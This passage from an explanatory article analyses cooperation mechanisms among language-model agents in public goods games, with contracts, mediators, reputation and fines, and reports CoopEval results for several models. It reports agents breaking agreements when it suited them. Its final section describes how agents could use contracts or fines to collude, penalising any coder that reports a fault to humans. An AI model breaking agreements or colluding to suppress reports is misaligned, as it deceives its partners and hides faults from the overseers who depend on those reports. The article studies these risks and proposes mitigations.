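Rounding up would let a player contribute slightly less without the others reducing their contributions. If one player commits to 9, the others see an average of 9.67, round it up and stay at 10. The player who committed to 9 gains 0.6, so full contribution is no longer an equilibrium.

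A player that rounds down never contributes more than the average of the others. With m between 1/N and 1, it therefore never ends up with less than it would have if nobody contributed. Full contribution is an equilibrium throughout this range, but only under certain conditions:

- **The promises are binding.** Otherwise a player could wait for the others to contribute and then withhold.
- **The others' promises depend on its contribution.** If the others contribute regardless, free riding still pays.
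- **The contract selects the right fixed point.** If everyone matches the average, everyone contributing nothing is also a fixed point. The theory assumes that players judge a set of promises by the fixed point they prefer.

For weakest-link problems, the recommended rule is to match the lowest contribution. An agent can then promise high effort without the risk of wasting it if someone else does little.

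Gudmundsson and Hougaard did not test their rules on AI agents. Experiments with other agreements suggest that it matters whether the agreements are binding. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language-model agents broke agreements when it suited them. Instructing them not to, or telling them that they would deal with each other repeatedly, reduced the problem but often made the agreements much less valuable. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) treats a contract as a record that lets an outside authority enforce what the agents agreed. Its agents performed poorly when their positions were unequal, as they would be in a team where testing is more burdensome for some agents than for others.

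### How the mechanisms compare

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several mechanisms using the same six language models. The models played four social dilemmas, including a three-player public goods game with m = 0.5, and were told to maximise their own points.

Under repetition, players had an 80% chance of meeting the same partners again after each round. Under reputation, they changed partners every round but saw their new partners' recent history. One version also showed the history of those partners' earlier partners.

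A mediator is a program that chooses an action for any player that delegates to it. In the design that Tewolde and colleagues use in their proof, the mediator contributes for everyone if all players delegate, and otherwise contributes nothing for those that did. A player that doesn't delegate therefore loses the others' contributions.

A contract makes players pay each other depending on what they do. If each contributor collects M per unit from every other player, contributing pays when

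m − 1 + M × (N − 1) > 0

so M has to be above (1 − m)/(N − 1). This is 0.2 in the four-player game and 0.1 in the team of nine. The payments cancel out if everyone contributes, so unlike fines they cost the group nothing.

The agents proposed mediators or contracts themselves and voted on which to use. In the table, 0% is the payoff when everyone free rides and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The public goods column covers only that game, and its figure also equals the share of players who contributed. Every other column is an average over the four dilemmas.

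| Mechanism | All models | Public goods game | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 3% | 11% | 9% | 13% | 14% | −13% | 9% |
| Repetition | 59% | 33% | 62% | 63% | 65% | 59% | 50% | 54% |
| Reputation | 32% | 17% | 38% | 28% | 20% | 33% | 34% | 40% |
| Reputation, longer history | 23% | 10% | 27% | 15% | 9% | 28% | 26% | 32% |
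| Mediator | 70% | 47% | 86% | 87% | 85% | 76% | 24% | 58% |
| Contract | 80% | 88% | 56% | 106% | 114% | 83% | 45% | 78% |

Contracts worked best overall and had the largest advantage in the public goods game. A model can score above 100% if the others pay it more than it pays them, and below 0% if the others take advantage of its contributions.

A contract can raise the group's total while hurting one of its members. Claude averaged 0.85 points under contracts in the public goods game, less than the 1 point each player gets if nobody contributes. That average has a wide margin of error, but Tewolde and colleagues also observed that Claude could be "overly nice" in these games.

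Mediators were less effective because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B did not consistently delegate to them. A mediator that requires everyone to take part can fail if a single agent opts out, so it would be more fragile in a larger team.

Reputation worked poorly partly because the models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no history. Showing the models more of the past made the results worse.

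Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users who switch to models that earn more. Scores rose to at least 99% with repetition, mediators or contracts, but fell to 2% without a mechanism. Selection can therefore favour contributing once a mechanism has made it profitable. But it is still an equilibrium for everyone to free ride and reject every contract.

These results may not carry over to agents that are not told to maximise their own points. In the threshold game, Huynh and colleagues paired language models with partners scripted so that any contribution would lose the model points. No model stopped contributing entirely, and two kept contributing even after the outcome was settled. Changing the payoffs may have little effect on agents that respond so weakly to them.

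### When others cannot see the effort

In these games, a program records every contribution exactly. Outside the games, a developer can count how many tests a coder ran, but it is much harder to tell whether the tests were any good. Results are an unreliable measure of effort, because a coder may test carefully and still miss a fault, or do no testing and happen to have no faults.

Suppose an agent receives a fine with probability q for each unit it withholds and, by mistake, with probability w for each unit it contributes. Contributing pays when

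f × (q − w) > 1 − m

In the team of nine, a fine above 0.8 is enough if the evidence is perfect. If agents are fined 50% of the time when they withhold and 30% of the time when they contribute, the fine has to be above 4. If they are equally likely to be fined either way, no fine can work. Contracts have the same problem when they pay for effort that nobody can verify.

Matching is no easier, because agents can only match what they observe. If the shared record shows only the number of tests, an agent can run many trivial tests and the others will match that number. A smart contract could hold a budget of computing time and release it for testing, but this would not ensure that an agent chose useful tests or fixed the problems they revealed.

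Mimicry and matching the average also work only if m is above 1/N, meaning that the group as a whole benefits from contributions. For the sepsis coders, a developer would first have to create such a benefit or impose a fine from outside.

### Cooperation on a harmful goal

The mechanisms can also sustain cooperation that harms people outside the group. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, the reputation system with a longer history, mediators and contracts can support any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the original game. Repetition and reputation do this only if future rounds are likely enough. The proof covers only the players' payoffs, and the researchers warn that agents could use these mechanisms to collude.

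Suppose nine coders would each lose a bonus if anyone reported a fault. They could sign a contract that makes any coder that reports one pay the others. The payment formula would be the same as in a contract that rewards testing, with the private gain from reporting in place of 1 − m. A manager that can impose fines could likewise punish the coder that reports.

A developer can reduce this risk by deciding which agreements the system will enforce and by exempting reports to humans from fines and contracts. Agents can still cooperate through repeated dealings, which need no outside enforcement.
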